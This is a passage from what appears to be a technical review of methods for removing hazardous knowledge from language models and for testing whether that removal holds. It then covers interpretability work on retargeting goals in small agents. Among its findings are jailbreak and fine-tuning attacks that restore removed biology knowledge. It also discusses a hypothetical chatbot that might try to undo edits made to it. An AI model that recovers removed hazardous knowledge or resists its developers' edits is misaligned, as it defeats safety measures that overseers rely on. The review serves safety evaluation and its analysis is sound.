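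A simpler method did about as well. It trains the core on general text alone, freezes it, and then trains a low-rank adapter (a small update of the same kind as ELM's) for each domain. However, several GRAM modules could be on at once without interfering, whereas the adapters got worse when combined. GRAM also worked better when labels were missing. With half of the data unlabeled, the GRAM model without its modules predicted the removed domains only as well as an ordinary model that had completed 60% of its training, compared with 85% for both filtering and adapters.

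The figure for a removed domain can be as high as sixty percent because a model can predict much of a virology paper from knowledge of ordinary English. Roland and colleagues suggest that this matters less in larger models, where more of the improvement comes from knowledge of the subject. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models on removed domains did widen as models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering. The researchers trained the two largest sizes only once each. At 5 billion parameters, GRAM's score on the retained virology was off the trend, and they marked their guess at the correct value on the graph.

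### Moving knowledge into removable experts

SGTM and GRAM both require training from scratch. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, adapt the idea to finished mixture-of-experts models. Each layer of such a model has many parallel feed-forward blocks, the experts, and a router that scores them for every token and uses only the few with the highest scores. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, for example, has 40 layers with 256 of these experts each and uses 8 per token. Their method, REX (Relocating into Removable EXperts), has five parts:

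1. Expansion. REX counts how often the router picks each expert on hazardous text and on general text. In every layer it copies the 8 experts with the largest difference, adds the copies as new experts, and scales down the originals to weaken them.
2. Masking. Hazardous text can update only the new experts, and general text only the original ones. While the model trains on general text, the router can't use the new experts at all. Attention and the other shared weights stay fixed.
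3. Routing losses. Two extra terms in the training objective steer hazardous tokens towards the new experts and keep general tokens away from them.
4. Excision. REX deletes the new experts and their entries in the router.
5. Cleanup. A light application of RMU to three early layers removes some of the hazardous knowledge left in the remaining weights.

The first routing loss depends on $\bar z$, the average share of the router's weight that goes to the new experts. With the settings for biology in Qwen3.5, it is

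$$6 \times \max(0,\ 0.75 - \bar z) \ \text{ for hazardous text}, \qquad \max(0,\ \bar z - 0.02) \ \text{ for general text}.$$

If the new experts get 60% of the weight on a hazardous batch, the loss is $6 \times 0.15 = 0.9$, and it falls to zero once they get 75%. On general text, the loss is zero as long as they get no more than 2%. The second loss, used only on general text, penalizes the router unless the best-scoring new expert is at least 0.1 below the lowest score that would get an expert chosen, so that the router still avoids the new experts without the mask.

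Across three models, this training raised the new experts' share on hazardous biology text from 17–27% to 65–76%. "Relocating" is a slightly misleading name for this, though. Jin and colleagues tested biology and cybersecurity on each model, and in four of the six cases, including biology in Qwen3.5, their settings kept the new experts fixed during this stage, so the new experts were only copies with a little noise added. The separation in those cases must have come from the router and from what the original experts lost.

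### What each part of REX contributes

The table gives the percentage of WMDP biology questions that each model answered correctly. Random guessing would get 25% right. Fine-tuning used 250 million tokens of ordinary instruction data from which Jin and colleagues had removed the life sciences.

| Treatment | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.2 | 83.4 | 78.9 |
| Excision only | 62.9 | 64.3 | 70.2 |
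| Cleanup only | 41.6 | 33.3 | 48.5 |
| Excision and cleanup | 32.4 | 29.6 | 33.6 |
| Cleanup only, then fine-tuning | 78.8 | 81.0 | 71.5 |
| Excision and cleanup, then fine-tuning | 63.0 | 64.6 | 55.7 |
| The same, but fine-tuned with the new experts attached | 42.8 | 55.0 | 41.3 |

Excision alone leaves most of the knowledge in place. RMU accounts for much of the low score before fine-tuning, but excision matters more afterwards. When Jin and colleagues ran nine existing unlearning methods on Qwen3.5, the best usable one was a separately tuned RMU, which lowered the score to 44.1%. Fine-tuning raised that score to 78.3%, while REX's score rose only from 32.4% to 42.8%.

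But that comparison favours REX. To reach 42.8%, Jin and colleagues put the new experts back, fine-tuned the whole model, and then deleted the experts again, along with whatever they had learned from the fine-tuning. A developer can do this before release, but someone who downloads the reduced model can only fine-tune what remains. Doing that brought the score to 63.0%, a rise of 30.6 points, which is not much less than RMU's 34.2.

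After fine-tuning, the reduced Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2 models ended up within half a point of their scores after excision alone. Fine-tuning seems to have undone the cleanup but not the excision. Gemma 4 doesn't fit this explanation, because its score stayed well below its score after excision alone. Qwen3.5 with REX reached 63.0%, which was still about 15 points below the fine-tuned RMU model, so deleting the experts had an effect that ordinary fine-tuning didn't reverse.

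On cybersecurity, fine-tuning restored less. Direct fine-tuning raised the reduced Qwen3.5's score from 28.2% to 35.9%, while the score with the new experts attached was 27.3%. With RMU, the score rose from 27.5% to 40.6%.

Other tests examined the separate parts of the training stage, using biology in Intern-S2. After excision, the full procedure left a score of 64.3%, compared with 68.4% for gradient masking alone, the rule REX shares with SGTM. Letting general text use the new experts gave 65.9%. Leaving out the routing losses while still hiding the new experts from general text gave 70.2%, which is worse than gradient masking alone, so the parts evidently depend on each other. The choice of experts clearly mattered too, because deleting 8 random original experts per layer instead of the new ones lowered the score only from 79.4% to 78.9%.

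The removal also lowered accuracy in neighbouring subjects. Qwen3.5's accuracy on ten biology and health subjects in MMLU fell from 86.9% to 66.9%, while its accuracy on the other subjects fell from 81.7% to 79.0%. Intern-S2 scored 85.8% on the ten subjects after cleanup alone, and adding excision lowered this to 68.2%. Losses of this size are serious for a model that has to answer medical questions, and they are hard to see in Qwen3.5's overall MMLU score of 77.2%.

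REX did produce a usable full version. With the new experts attached, the fine-tuned Qwen3.5 scored 81.7% on the hazardous biology questions, compared with 84.0% for the original model after the same fine-tuning. Across all six cases the difference was 2.3 to 6.0 points, so approved researchers would lose fairly little accuracy.

### Shared weights and the limits of the tests

Every method here leaves some weights that serve both the domain and other subjects. GRAM's modules share their attention blocks, and REX never changes attention while it separates the experts. Qwen3.5 scored 62.9% after excision, which gives some idea of how much knowledge can remain outside the removable part of a model that has already learned the domain. Training from scratch avoids some of this, but Roland and colleagues accept that clean separation may be impossible with any method if the domain overlaps heavily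 with knowledge worth keeping.

The relearning tests differ too much to rank the methods. Shilov and colleagues used up to 92 million tokens of biology. Roland and colleagues used about half a million tokens from each removed domain. They call this a limited attack and expect that more data would recover part of the ability. Jin and colleagues used the most text, but none of it was meant to restore hazardous knowledge. They report no attack that fine-tunes the reduced model on virology papers, and the result of such an attack is what a developer would most want to know before publishing the weights.

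The measures are also indirect. The evaluations of SGTM and GRAM measured how well the models predict text. Shilov and colleagues considered their models too small for WMDP to give meaningful results. The REX experiments used much larger models, but their main measure of hazardous knowledge was a multiple-choice test. Roland and colleagues didn't test whether GRAM's separation survives the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, so this remains unclear.

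All of these results come from the people who developed the methods. Alex Cloud co-wrote the papers on gradient routing, SGTM and GRAM. Jin and colleagues themselves searched for good settings for each of the nine methods they compared with REX, but an independent comparison could still change the ranking, as the conflicting RMU results on Llama 3 8B suggest.

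## Testing whether the domain is gone

When developers say that a domain is gone from a model, they may mean that the model doesn't answer questions about it, that the model doesn't contain the knowledge, or that nobody can easily train the knowledge back in. Each claim needs its own evidence. If a model refuses every question about virology, the first claim is true but the other two may not be.

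It makes sense to begin with the tests that need the least compute, since an early failure often makes the later ones unnecessary:

1. Ask about the removed domain in several formats, and look for the answers in the model's activations.
2. Test the subjects that should have stayed, starting with the closest.
3. Train the model on one part of the domain and test it on another.
4. Compare the results with those of a model that never learned the domain.

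### Multiple-choice scores and guessing

Most evaluations start with multiple-choice questions because a program can mark them. A guesser's score varies around 25%, with a standard error on $n$ questions of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.25 \times 0.75}{n}}.$$

For the 1,273 biology questions in WMDP, the standard error of a random guesser's score is 1.2 percentage points, so a guesser will usually score between 22.6% and 27.4%. With only 100 questions, the range is about 16.5% to 33.5%.

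A score well below the range expected from guessing, such as 10%, is suspicious, because a model can reliably avoid the right answers only if it still distinguishes them from the wrong ones. For instance, unlearning might have pushed the correct option to the bottom of the model's ranking, in which case anyone could get most questions right by picking the option the model rated least likely. A more innocent explanation is a preference for one letter, since a model that always picks A scores the share of answers that are A. An evaluator can check for this by changing the order of the options. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) measured unlearning only on questions that the original model answered correctly in all 24 possible orders.

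### Shortcuts in the WMDP questions

A model can also score above chance without knowing much biology, for example by picking the longest answer. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* reports that options such as "All of the above" are usually correct, and that Gemma 2B, a small Google model, tended to choose them whatever the other options were. When O'Brien and colleagues gave three larger models the options without the questions, the models still scored between 50% and 55%.

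A model that answers correctly without seeing the question may still be using knowledge. *BenchMarker* (2026) points out that the model may work out the question from the options and then answer it. To check for this, an evaluator can ask the model to guess the missing question and compare the guess with the real one.

Results from *Deep Ignorance* suggest that WMDP's shortcut questions partly measure knowledge. These are the 405 questions that O'Brien and colleagues left out of their main test as too easy to guess. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from models trained with and without a filter for hazardous biology.

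| Training data | All questions | Shortcut questions | Other questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8 | 73.3 | 43.2 |
| Looser filter | 41.2 | 56.8 | 33.9 |
| Stricter filter | 39.9 | 49.1 | 34.7 |

The stricter filter lowered the model's score by 24 points on the shortcut questions and by less than 9 on the others. If the shortcuts required no biology, filtering should have had little effect on the shortcut questions. Dropping them therefore also discards some questions that measure knowledge.

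The table also shows that 25% is the wrong target for the full set, because models trained on very little hazardous biology still score about 40%. RMU and ELM often leave a model lower, at around 30%. The comparison is rough because the models differ, but it suggests that unlearning also damages a model's ability to make sensible guesses about biology.

O'Brien and colleagues also tested whether their filtered models scored low because the filter had removed too many exam-style texts. They trained a filtered and an unfiltered model on about 99,000 multiple-choice documents, after removing any that their blocklist flagged. Both models gained about two points on the questions without shortcuts, and the gap between them remained.

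A model can also seem to regain knowledge by using shortcuts, such as picking the longest answer. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) examined 28 cybersecurity questions after an attack on an unlearned Llama 3.1 8B. The longest option was correct for 52% of the 21 questions on which accuracy rose, but for only 14% of the other 7. The answer to one question, that a testing tool's `-max_len` flag sets a maximum length, could be guessed from the flag's name. Some of the recovery may therefore have been better guessing, though 28 questions are too few to be sure.

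### Different wordings and formats

*Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* uses the term under-forgetting for knowledge that seems to be gone but comes back when someone asks in another way. Its test, SUITE, covers four topics, including the Challenger disaster, with 25 facts about each. It uses three kinds of question:

- A direct question names the event and asks for a fact, such as how many seconds after liftoff the Challenger broke apart.
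- A reverse question gives the fact and asks for the event, such as which shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff.
- An indirect question asks for the fact without naming the event, for instance by referring to the disaster of January 1986.

Each question comes in 15 versions, and a fact counts as forgotten only if none of them reveals it. The table shows the percentage of facts about the Challenger disaster that Llama 3.2 3B still revealed after unlearning with a forget set that contained only direct questions.

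| Method | Direct | Direct or indirect | Reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92 | 92 | 100 |
| Gradient difference | 0 | 12 | 8 |
| NPO | 16 | 28 | 92 |
| RMU | 4 | 80 | 100 |

RMU looks nearly perfect on direct questions but fails on the others. The reverse scores somewhat exaggerate this failure, because all the reverse questions for a topic have the same answer, so one surviving association could be enough to answer them all. The indirect questions are better evidence against RMU. When the training data included reverse questions and a wider range of facts to keep, the share of facts revealed in response to at least one question fell from 96% to 12% for NPO but was still 100% for RMU.

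The result also depends on how the evaluator scores the answers. She can compare the probabilities of the letters A to D, compare the average probability of each answer's text, or read what the model writes. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared these methods on an unlearned model after adding an automated jailbreak to the prompts. The model scored 53.9% by the letters and 26.3% by its written answers, so the removal appears to have failed on the first measure and succeeded on the second. The paper recommends reporting the results for every format side by side. The original model's scores belong in the same table, since written answers are harder for any model.

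Jailbreaks can also reveal differences between methods that perform similarly on ordinary questions. Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2026), in *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, tried several jailbreaks and reported the highest score. Before the attacks, Llama 3 8B scored 25.0% on hazardous biology after RMU and 26.1% after SimNPO, a simpler version of NPO. Under attack, it scored 28.1% with RMU and 60.1% with SimNPO. RMU was clearly harder to break, but it had also lowered the model's MMLU score from 60.1% to 40.2%, so some of its resistance may have come from general damage. Diamant and colleagues left out one automated attack because its prompts often gave away part of the answer.

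An evaluator can also train a probe, a small classifier that picks the right answer from the model's activations. If the probe works on questions it wasn't trained on, the model still computes something that reveals the answer. A probe that fails is weak evidence of removal, because the knowledge may be in weights that the model doesn't use for those questions. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, note that probes did badly on RMU models that people could still jailbreak.

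Tests for memorised text are also one-sided. The adversarial compression ratio is the length of a text divided by the length of the shortest prompt that makes the model produce it. A high ratio suggests that the text is stored in the weights, because such a short prompt is unlikely to contain it. Feng and colleagues recommend treating a positive result as proof that unlearning failed and a negative result as inconclusive.

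### Damage to neighbouring subjects

Over-forgetting is the opposite error, the loss of knowledge outside the target. Diamant and colleagues tested for it with harmless questions close to the hazardous ones. The table gives the percentage of questions Zephyr-7B answered correctly before and after it unlearned biology.

| Test | Before | After RMU | After ELM |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 58.7 | 57.6 | 52.8 |
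| School and college biology in MMLU | 72.0 | 69.2 | 46.3 |
| Harmless questions close to the target | 98 | 47 | 28 |

RMU lowered scores by one point on MMLU, three on general biology and 51 on the closest questions, so someone who checked only MMLU would have missed nearly all the damage. A language model wrote the close questions, 100 for each domain, and a human expert checked only those on cybersecurity. The original models answered nearly all the close questions correctly, which suggests that these are easier, or easier to guess, than the hazardous questions. A drop of 51 points is too large to be due to chance, but 100 questions are too few to rank methods that differ by only a few points.

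*Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* measures how far the damage spreads, using 16 groups of questions at increasing distances from the target. The closest group covers other facts about the same shuttle, such as the year of its first flight. After RMU, Llama 3.2 3B's score on this group fell from 44% to 0%, while its score on unrelated general knowledge fell only from 86% to 84%.

Two further sets of questions help show what the model reacts to. One set has the same form as the forgotten questions but a different subject, such as Usain Bolt's time in the 100 metres. The other uses words from the forgotten questions in another context, such as the depth of Challenger Deep in the Pacific. When asked which letter in the word "Challenger" is the first to appear twice, the RMU model repeated the word "Answer". It had learned to react to the name, which in this training data appeared only in questions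 it was supposed to forget.

This kind of failure is easy to miss if the forget and retain questions never overlap. Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue that methods can score well on separate sets by merely recognising which set a question belongs to. They found that even a loose connection between the two sets, in ordinary questions not designed to attack the model, could bring back supposedly removed information or ruin answers the model should have kept. Real questions can involve both sets, such as a request for help with a Python script to analyse virus samples.

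After unlearning Harry Potter, a model might also refuse questions about *Fantastic Beasts*. *Harmonizing Multi-Objective LLM Unlearning via Unified Domain Representation and Bidirectional Logit Distillation* (Zhong, Liu and Zhu, 2026) calls this over-refusal. A multiple-choice test that compares the probabilities of four letters can't detect it, because the test always takes one of the letters as the answer. The evaluator has to read written answers and count the correct, wrong, refused and unintelligible ones separately. Wrong answers can also do harm. In one example from *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, a model invented damaging allegations about a real person after unlearning with gradient difference.

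### The grid of subjects

Casper suggested in the comments under his post that these measurements go in a grid, with a row for each removed subject and a column for each tested subject. The small example below uses invented scores, given as percentages of correct answers to four-option questions.

| Subject removed | Virology | Immunology | Chemistry | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65 | 70 | 60 | 55 |
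| Virology | 27 | 52 | 58 | 55 |
| Immunology | 41 | 26 | 59 | 54 |
| Chemistry | 55 | 61 | 28 | 53 |
| Programming | 64 | 70 | 57 | 26 |

With a perfect method, the score for each removed subject would fall to the level of a model that had never learned it, and the other scores would match the first row. In this grid, every removal works, but the biological subjects damage each other. Because a guesser scores 25%, the share of immunology that survives the removal of virology is

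$$\frac{52-25}{70-25} = 60\%.$$

Removing immunology leaves only 40% of virology by the same measure, so the damage isn't symmetrical. If the grid had 57 subjects, as MMLU does, the 18-point loss in immunology would lower the average by only 0.3 points.

Low scores across a whole row would suggest that the developer applied the method too strongly to that subject. Low scores down a column, as for virology here, suggest that the subject depends on many others. A developer who wants to remove only virology could run just that row, but the other rows help show whether the damage comes from the method or the subject.

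### Training on part of the domain

In 2024 Deeb and Roger proposed a test to tell whether unlearning has removed knowledge or only made it hard to reach. They start with a strict definition of removal. If $Y$ is the answer to a question, $\theta$ the original weights and $U$ the unlearning method, the information is gone when

$$I(U(\theta);\,Y) = 0.$$

$I$ is mutual information, which measures how much you can learn about one quantity from another. If $I$ is zero, someone who examined the unlearned weights could only guess whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949.

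Nobody can compute this for a large model, so evaluators approximate it with facts that can't be inferred from each other. Knowing when Juan Carlos I became King of Spain, for instance, doesn't help anyone work out when *Pac-Man* came out. The developer makes the model unlearn all the facts and divides them at random into two groups. The evaluator then trains the unlearned model on one group and tests it on the other. If the scores on the second group rise, the training can't have taught the model those answers, so they must still have been in the weights.

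Deeb and Roger worked mainly with Llama 3 8B and used four collections of facts: dates of twentieth-century events, subjects from MMLU, 785 questions from WMDP with little overlap, and randomly generated birthdays. They trained on 628 questions at a time and tested on 157. The methods were gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers, and they set each so that it cost no more than 5% of the accuracy on knowledge to keep. They measured the result with

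$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{unlearned model's score after retraining}}{\text{original model's score after the same retraining}}.$$

The recovery rate was at least 88% for every method on the three collections that the model had learned in its original training. But on the birthdays, which the model had learned in a separate round of fine-tuning, the rate was below 35% after gradient difference or training on wrong answers. That is close to no recovery, because correct guesses also count towards the rate. If the original model scores 80%, for example, a model that only guesses has a recovery rate of 31%. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuned facts are easier to remove because fine-tuning changes a model only superficially. If so, tests that use invented facts, such as the popular TOFU benchmark about fictitious authors, may make unlearning look more thorough than it is.

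They also checked the test on a model built to keep the birthdays in its early layers but suppress them in its later ones. Unlearning had lowered this model's score to 35%, and retraining raised it to 83%. The test can therefore find hidden knowledge, at least in this artificial case. It might miss facts that are hidden separately, each in a different place, because training on some of them wouldn't uncover the rest.

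The method depends on the facts being independent. An earlier version of the birthday dataset accidentally included a few names twice, and Deeb and Roger were able to recover the forgotten birthdays with it. When they replaced the duplicates after a reviewer's question, most of the recovery disappeared for two of the three methods. They also say that the test doesn't work for skills such as coding, because programming is hard to divide into independent parts.

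### Tests that teach the answers

Feng and colleagues argue that some recovery tests put new information into the model, so a good score afterwards doesn't prove that the old knowledge survived. They trained Phi-1.5, a small model released before TOFU existed, on multiple-choice questions about some of TOFU's fictitious authors. Its score on held-out questions rose significantly, although it could never have learned those answers. It had apparently picked up patterns in how the questions were written.

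A prompt could also carry information into a model. The automated jailbreak in this dispute, an improved version of GCG, adds a string of 100 tokens. With a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, such a string can hold

$$100 \times \log_2 32{,}000 \approx 1{,}500 \text{ bits}.$$

Specifying the right option for 55% of 1,300 four-option questions takes $1{,}300 \times 2 \times 0.55 = 1{,}430$ bits, so the answers could in principle fit in a string added to the prompts. To show that this might matter, Feng and colleagues trained a copy of Llama 3.2 1B on the WMDP biology test until it had memorised the questions, then searched for a string that worked on that copy. Adding this string to the original model's prompts raised the model's score from 39.9% to 53.8%.

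This experiment is less conclusive than it looks because the string may have carried answers over from the copy, or it may only have helped a small model use what it already knew. A limit on how much a string can hold doesn't show what it contains.

The objection is strongest where the training is long, the training and test questions look alike, and the gain is small. It is weaker against another result that Feng and colleagues cite. RMU had lowered a model's score on hazardous biology from 64.4% to 29.9%, and training on only five harmless examples raised it to 62.4%. That gain amounts to about 400 questions. Five examples can't contain that many answers, and even a model that learned always to pick the longest option would score only about 46%. But the format still matters. Feng and colleagues found weaker recovery, particularly after NPO, when they compared the texts of the answers instead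 of their letters.

The 2024 conclusion about RMU therefore probably still holds. It is also hard to see what shortcut would let a model infer the year of one event from the year of another. But the dispute changes what an evaluator should report. Feng and colleagues want a fixed limit on how much information a test may introduce, and tests that resemble the way people will use the model. An evaluator could also give the same training to a model that never learned the domain. Deeb and Roger did this for the birthdays, and the model scored at most 31.2%, not far above guessing. They had no such model for the dates of events or the WMDP questions.

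### Comparison with a model that never learned the domain

The usual ideal for unlearning is a model trained from scratch on the same data without the domain. It shows what score to expect on each test, which can be well above guessing. It also gives a standard for relearning. An evaluator trains both models until they come within a chosen margin of the original model's score, and computes

$$r = \frac{\text{training the unlearned model needs}}{\text{training the model that never learned the domain needs}}.$$

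If $r$ is close to 1, the unlearned model has no head start. In the biology experiment by Shilov and colleagues, with the strictly filtered model as the standard, $r$ was about 0.14 for RMU and 1 for SGTM.

If $r$ is above 1, the unlearning may have damaged the model's ability to learn, or the developer may have used a method designed to slow fine-tuning down, so the value doesn't mean that the removal was better than perfect. Resistance to fine-tuning can be useful, but it may depend on how the evaluator trains the model. Deeb and Roger tested one such method, RepNoise, and after trying many training settings they reached the same accuracy as they did by fine-tuning the original model. Without such a search, an evaluator can greatly overestimate $r$.

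The comparison takes a lot of compute because it requires training the second model. Each model for *Deep Ignorance* took about five days to train on 128 Nvidia H100 processors, and commercial models can be far larger. A developer able to train a clean model might as well release it instead of the unlearned one. The ratio is therefore most useful for validating a method on small models, in the hope that the result carries over to large ones.

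*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) calls this kind of retraining infeasible for modern language models and notes that evaluators use substitutes, with no common standard. The usual substitute is a fixed set of questions. Thaker and colleagues surveyed 72 unlearning papers from 2024 and found that 82% used separate forget and retain questions, and 31% used TOFU or WMDP. The creators of both benchmarks had warned against relying on them alone, but some papers tested unlearning only on WMDP.

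Thaker and colleagues call unlearning benchmarks a limited and sometimes misleading measure of progress. One reason is that developers can see the test questions and adjust their methods until the scores look good. Questions that developers never see would help with this. The benchmarks also don't always make clear what a good score would be. If a question meant to test retained knowledge depends on something the developer removed, successful unlearning should lower the score on it. A comparison model that never learned the removed domain would help show what score to expect.

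### What each test supports

The table assumes that the original model did well on the same test and that the evaluator has ruled out shortcuts.

| Test and result | Claim it supports | What may still be true |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice score at the level of a model that never learned the domain | The model does not answer in this format | It answers in another format |
| No correct answers to open, paraphrased, reverse or indirect questions | The model does not answer | A jailbreak brings the answers out |
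| No correct answers under several jailbreaks | The model does not answer, even under attack | An untried attack works |
| Probes of the activations find no answers | The model does not know (weak support) | The knowledge is in weights that the questions don't bring into use |
| Training on some facts does not restore others | The model does not know | It hides each fact separately |
| Relearning takes as long as for a model that never learned the domain, over many training settings | The model cannot easily relearn | Anyone with enough data can still teach it the domain |
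| Neighbouring subjects keep their scores | None of the three, but it shows that the removal was selective | The domain is still there |

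## Finding a goal inside a network and redirecting it

Removing the facts that a harmful goal relies on may not stop a system from pursuing that goal. *How model editing could help with the alignment problem* makes this argument with an imaginary chatbot that aims to get people to eat poisonous mushrooms. Its developers list the poisonous species, such as the death cap and the autumn skullcap, and where each one grows. They then edit the chatbot to replace each true location with a random word of a similar kind. Even if the edits work perfectly and the chatbot can't tell anyone where to find a death cap, it may still try to get people to eat poisonous mushrooms.

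It could still tell users that foraging is easy, exaggerate the health benefits of wild fungi and dismiss the usual precautions. It could tell someone who distrusts the government that governments have already eradicated poisonous mushrooms and that the food industry is hiding this. These tactics require only a general idea of mushrooms and poison. If the edits had removed that too, a user could restore it by asking whether a mushroom is poisonous or by pasting in an article. A more capable system might tell a cooperative user which facts it was missing, or notice inconsistencies in its knowledge and try to undo the edits.

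The argument is convincing if the chatbot has such an aim, but the post assumes this. Describing the death cap's habitat when asked shows that a chatbot has the knowledge, but it isn't evidence of an aim. Removing the knowledge would deal with most of the danger from that chatbot, because the danger comes from the person asking. If the chatbot also recommended wild mushrooms to people who asked for a recipe, that would be better evidence of an aim. Even then, the edits would do some good, since encouraging careless foraging probably poisons fewer people than giving directions to a death cap. But the chatbot would remain dangerous until someone changed its goal.

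### Retargeting the search

In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), the alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed changing the goal directly, a strategy he calls retargeting the search. Search here means generating possible plans, predicting their results and choosing the best. The strategy depends on four premises:

1. The system contains a general-purpose search process.
2. The process takes its target as an input, so the same process can serve different goals.
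3. The system represents a suitable target, such as what the user intends, in concepts that people can identify.
4. People can overwrite the current target with the new one.

Wentworth takes the idea of an internal search process from *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper arguing that training can produce systems with internal search and goals of their own. His account of the concepts relies on the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that different minds learning about the same world arrive at many of the same concepts.

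A commenter on Wentworth's post doubted that trained systems would contain a general search, because search is inefficient compared with rules of thumb. A system that can perform $10^{15}$ operations can't compare $10^{100}$ plans. It might compare ten plans or a million, but then most of the work is in proposing them, so changing the goal used to choose among them might have little effect.

Wentworth replied that search doesn't have to go through every plan. An algorithm called A*, for instance, finds a path through a maze by exploring first the squares with the lowest value of

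$$f(s) = g(s) + h(s),$$

where $g(s)$ is the number of steps taken to reach square $s$ and $h(s)$ is an estimate of the distance left. One way to get the estimate is to ignore the walls and measure in a straight line. If a square is 4 steps from the start and the target is 3 squares to the right and 4 up, then $h = 5$ and $f = 9$. When someone moves the target, the same rule gives a new estimate. Wentworth expects general systems to have methods like this, which produce shortcuts for whatever target they are given.

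Many shortcuts work for only one target, though. Another commenter gave the example of the chess program Stockfish, which searches through moves but judges positions by rules that concern only winning. To make it collect pawns instead, someone could keep the search but would have to replace the rules and recompute the tables of solved endgames. The commenter expected training to favour specialised shortcuts because they can make a system many times faster. Someone replying in the same thread agreed about narrow systems but argued that the greatest risk would come from general ones.

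Wentworth's evidence that a general system can switch targets comes from people. One man's job had included building a prototype of an office, finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice and shipping books abroad by Christmas. The first commenter asked what would happen to the part of such a system that chooses the targets. Wentworth answered that a search process often calls itself to solve smaller problems, and that only the outermost call needs a new target, so the system could still set its own subgoals. The commenter found this design plausible but expected real systems to be more closely fitted to their training. People are also imperfect evidence, because Wentworth thinks they mostly act out of habit. He expects a person with one permanently fixed target to be quite unlike a normal human.

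The premise about concepts may be harder to satisfy. *The Pointer Resolution Problem* objects that a system's concepts for the things we care about could be very fuzzy. Wentworth expects that people would have to compose the target in the system's internal language, and guesses that "user intention" would be easier to express than "human values". He adds that if the system has no identifiable concepts, many other alignment plans probably fail too. But as the first commenter pointed out, some plans can use a partial understanding of the network. If two AI systems debate each other, for example, one could point out signs that the other is thinking about making pathogens, whereas retargeting can't use such signs.

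People would still have to choose the right target, even with a perfect tool for overwriting it. Wentworth doesn't consider the strategy robust enough for a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be disastrous. He also thinks developers would probably have to retarget the search repeatedly during training, before the system becomes misaligned. If the premises hold, the strategy solves inner alignment, the problem of making a system's actual goal match the intended one. He suggests that a system may not be very dangerous if the premises fail. That seems doubtful for the mushroom chatbot, which could do harm with little more than a set of persuasive habits.

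### A maze agent with two goals

Researchers have tried something similar in small game-playing networks. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied an agent that navigates mazes to reach cheese. Another group had trained the agent, a network with 3.5 million parameters, on mazes where the cheese was always in a small region at the top right. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top-right corner.

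Mini and colleagues collected about 5,000 mazes with a decision square, where the paths to the cheese and the corner separate. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. A statistical model using only three distances predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether it would. Cheese that was further away generally attracted the agent less. The agent therefore seems to have had at least two goals, and the layout of the maze affected which one it pursued.

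The network has 128 channels about halfway through, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations that roughly preserves the layout of the maze. The researchers inspected these by eye and found 11 channels with high activations where the cheese was. To test whether these channels affected behaviour, they ran the agent in one maze while replacing the activations in the 11 channels with those from a second maze. Across 200 mazes, this changed the most likely move at the decision square 40% of the time when the cheese was somewhere else in the second maze, and 11% of the time when it was in the same place.

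If the channels encoded only the cheese's position, the swap should have had almost no effect when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes. A further test gave weaker results. Averaged over all the squares of 30 mazes, the swap changed the probabilities of the agent's moves by 1.26% when the second maze had its cheese in a random place and by 0.88% when the cheese was in the same place as in the first. Swapping 11 randomly chosen channels changed them by 0.5–0.6%.

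Mini and colleagues then redirected the agent by raising a single activation, out of 32,768, at the position where they wanted it to go. The agent often went there and ignored the real cheese. They measured the effect with

$$P = \left(\prod_{i=0}^{t-1}\pi(a_i \mid s_i)\right)^{1/t},$$

where $t$ is the number of steps on the shortest path to the chosen square and $\pi(a_i \mid s_i)$ is the probability of the correct move at each step. In 13-by-13 mazes without cheese, $P$ averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11.

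These figures are typical probabilities for one step, not the share of runs in which the agent reached the square. With a probability of 0.695 per step, it would follow a ten-step path without a wrong move only about 2.6% of the time, although it might still arrive after a detour. The edits worked less well for squares far from the route to the top-right corner. Putting real cheese on a square worked better than either edit, which suggests other parts of the network also track the cheese.

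In another experiment, the researchers recorded the agent's activations with and without cheese in the maze, then subtracted the difference from its activations while it ran. The agent became less likely to go to the cheese, and in many mazes it behaved as if the cheese weren't there. Adding the difference did not make it seek cheese more often. The edit may therefore have changed the agent's information about where the cheese was without changing its goal of reaching it.

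A second vector, computed from a maze with an open path to the extreme top right, came closer to changing the balance between the goals. Adding it made the agent more likely to go to the corner, but subtracting it didn't make that less likely. All of these interventions changed the network's activations rather than its weights.

### Changing plans in Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto target squares. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable, and a good player has to plan ahead. Several groups have looked for plans inside DRC networks, which process the board several times before each move.

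Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained probes to read such a network's plans from its activations. For each square, one probe predicted whether a box would later leave it and in which direction, and another made similar predictions about the agent. Together, these predictions formed routes, which the agent seemed to build forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.

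To test whether the agent used these plans, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels with a short and a long route for the agent, and 200 more with two such routes for a box. The agent normally took the short route. They added the probes' vectors to the activations to mark the short route as unused and to point the agent or the box along the long one. The table shows how often the agent then solved the level by the long route, compared with adding random vectors instead. Results for the random vectors varied widely between sets.

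| Layer edited | Agent's route | Agent's route, random vectors | Box's route | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
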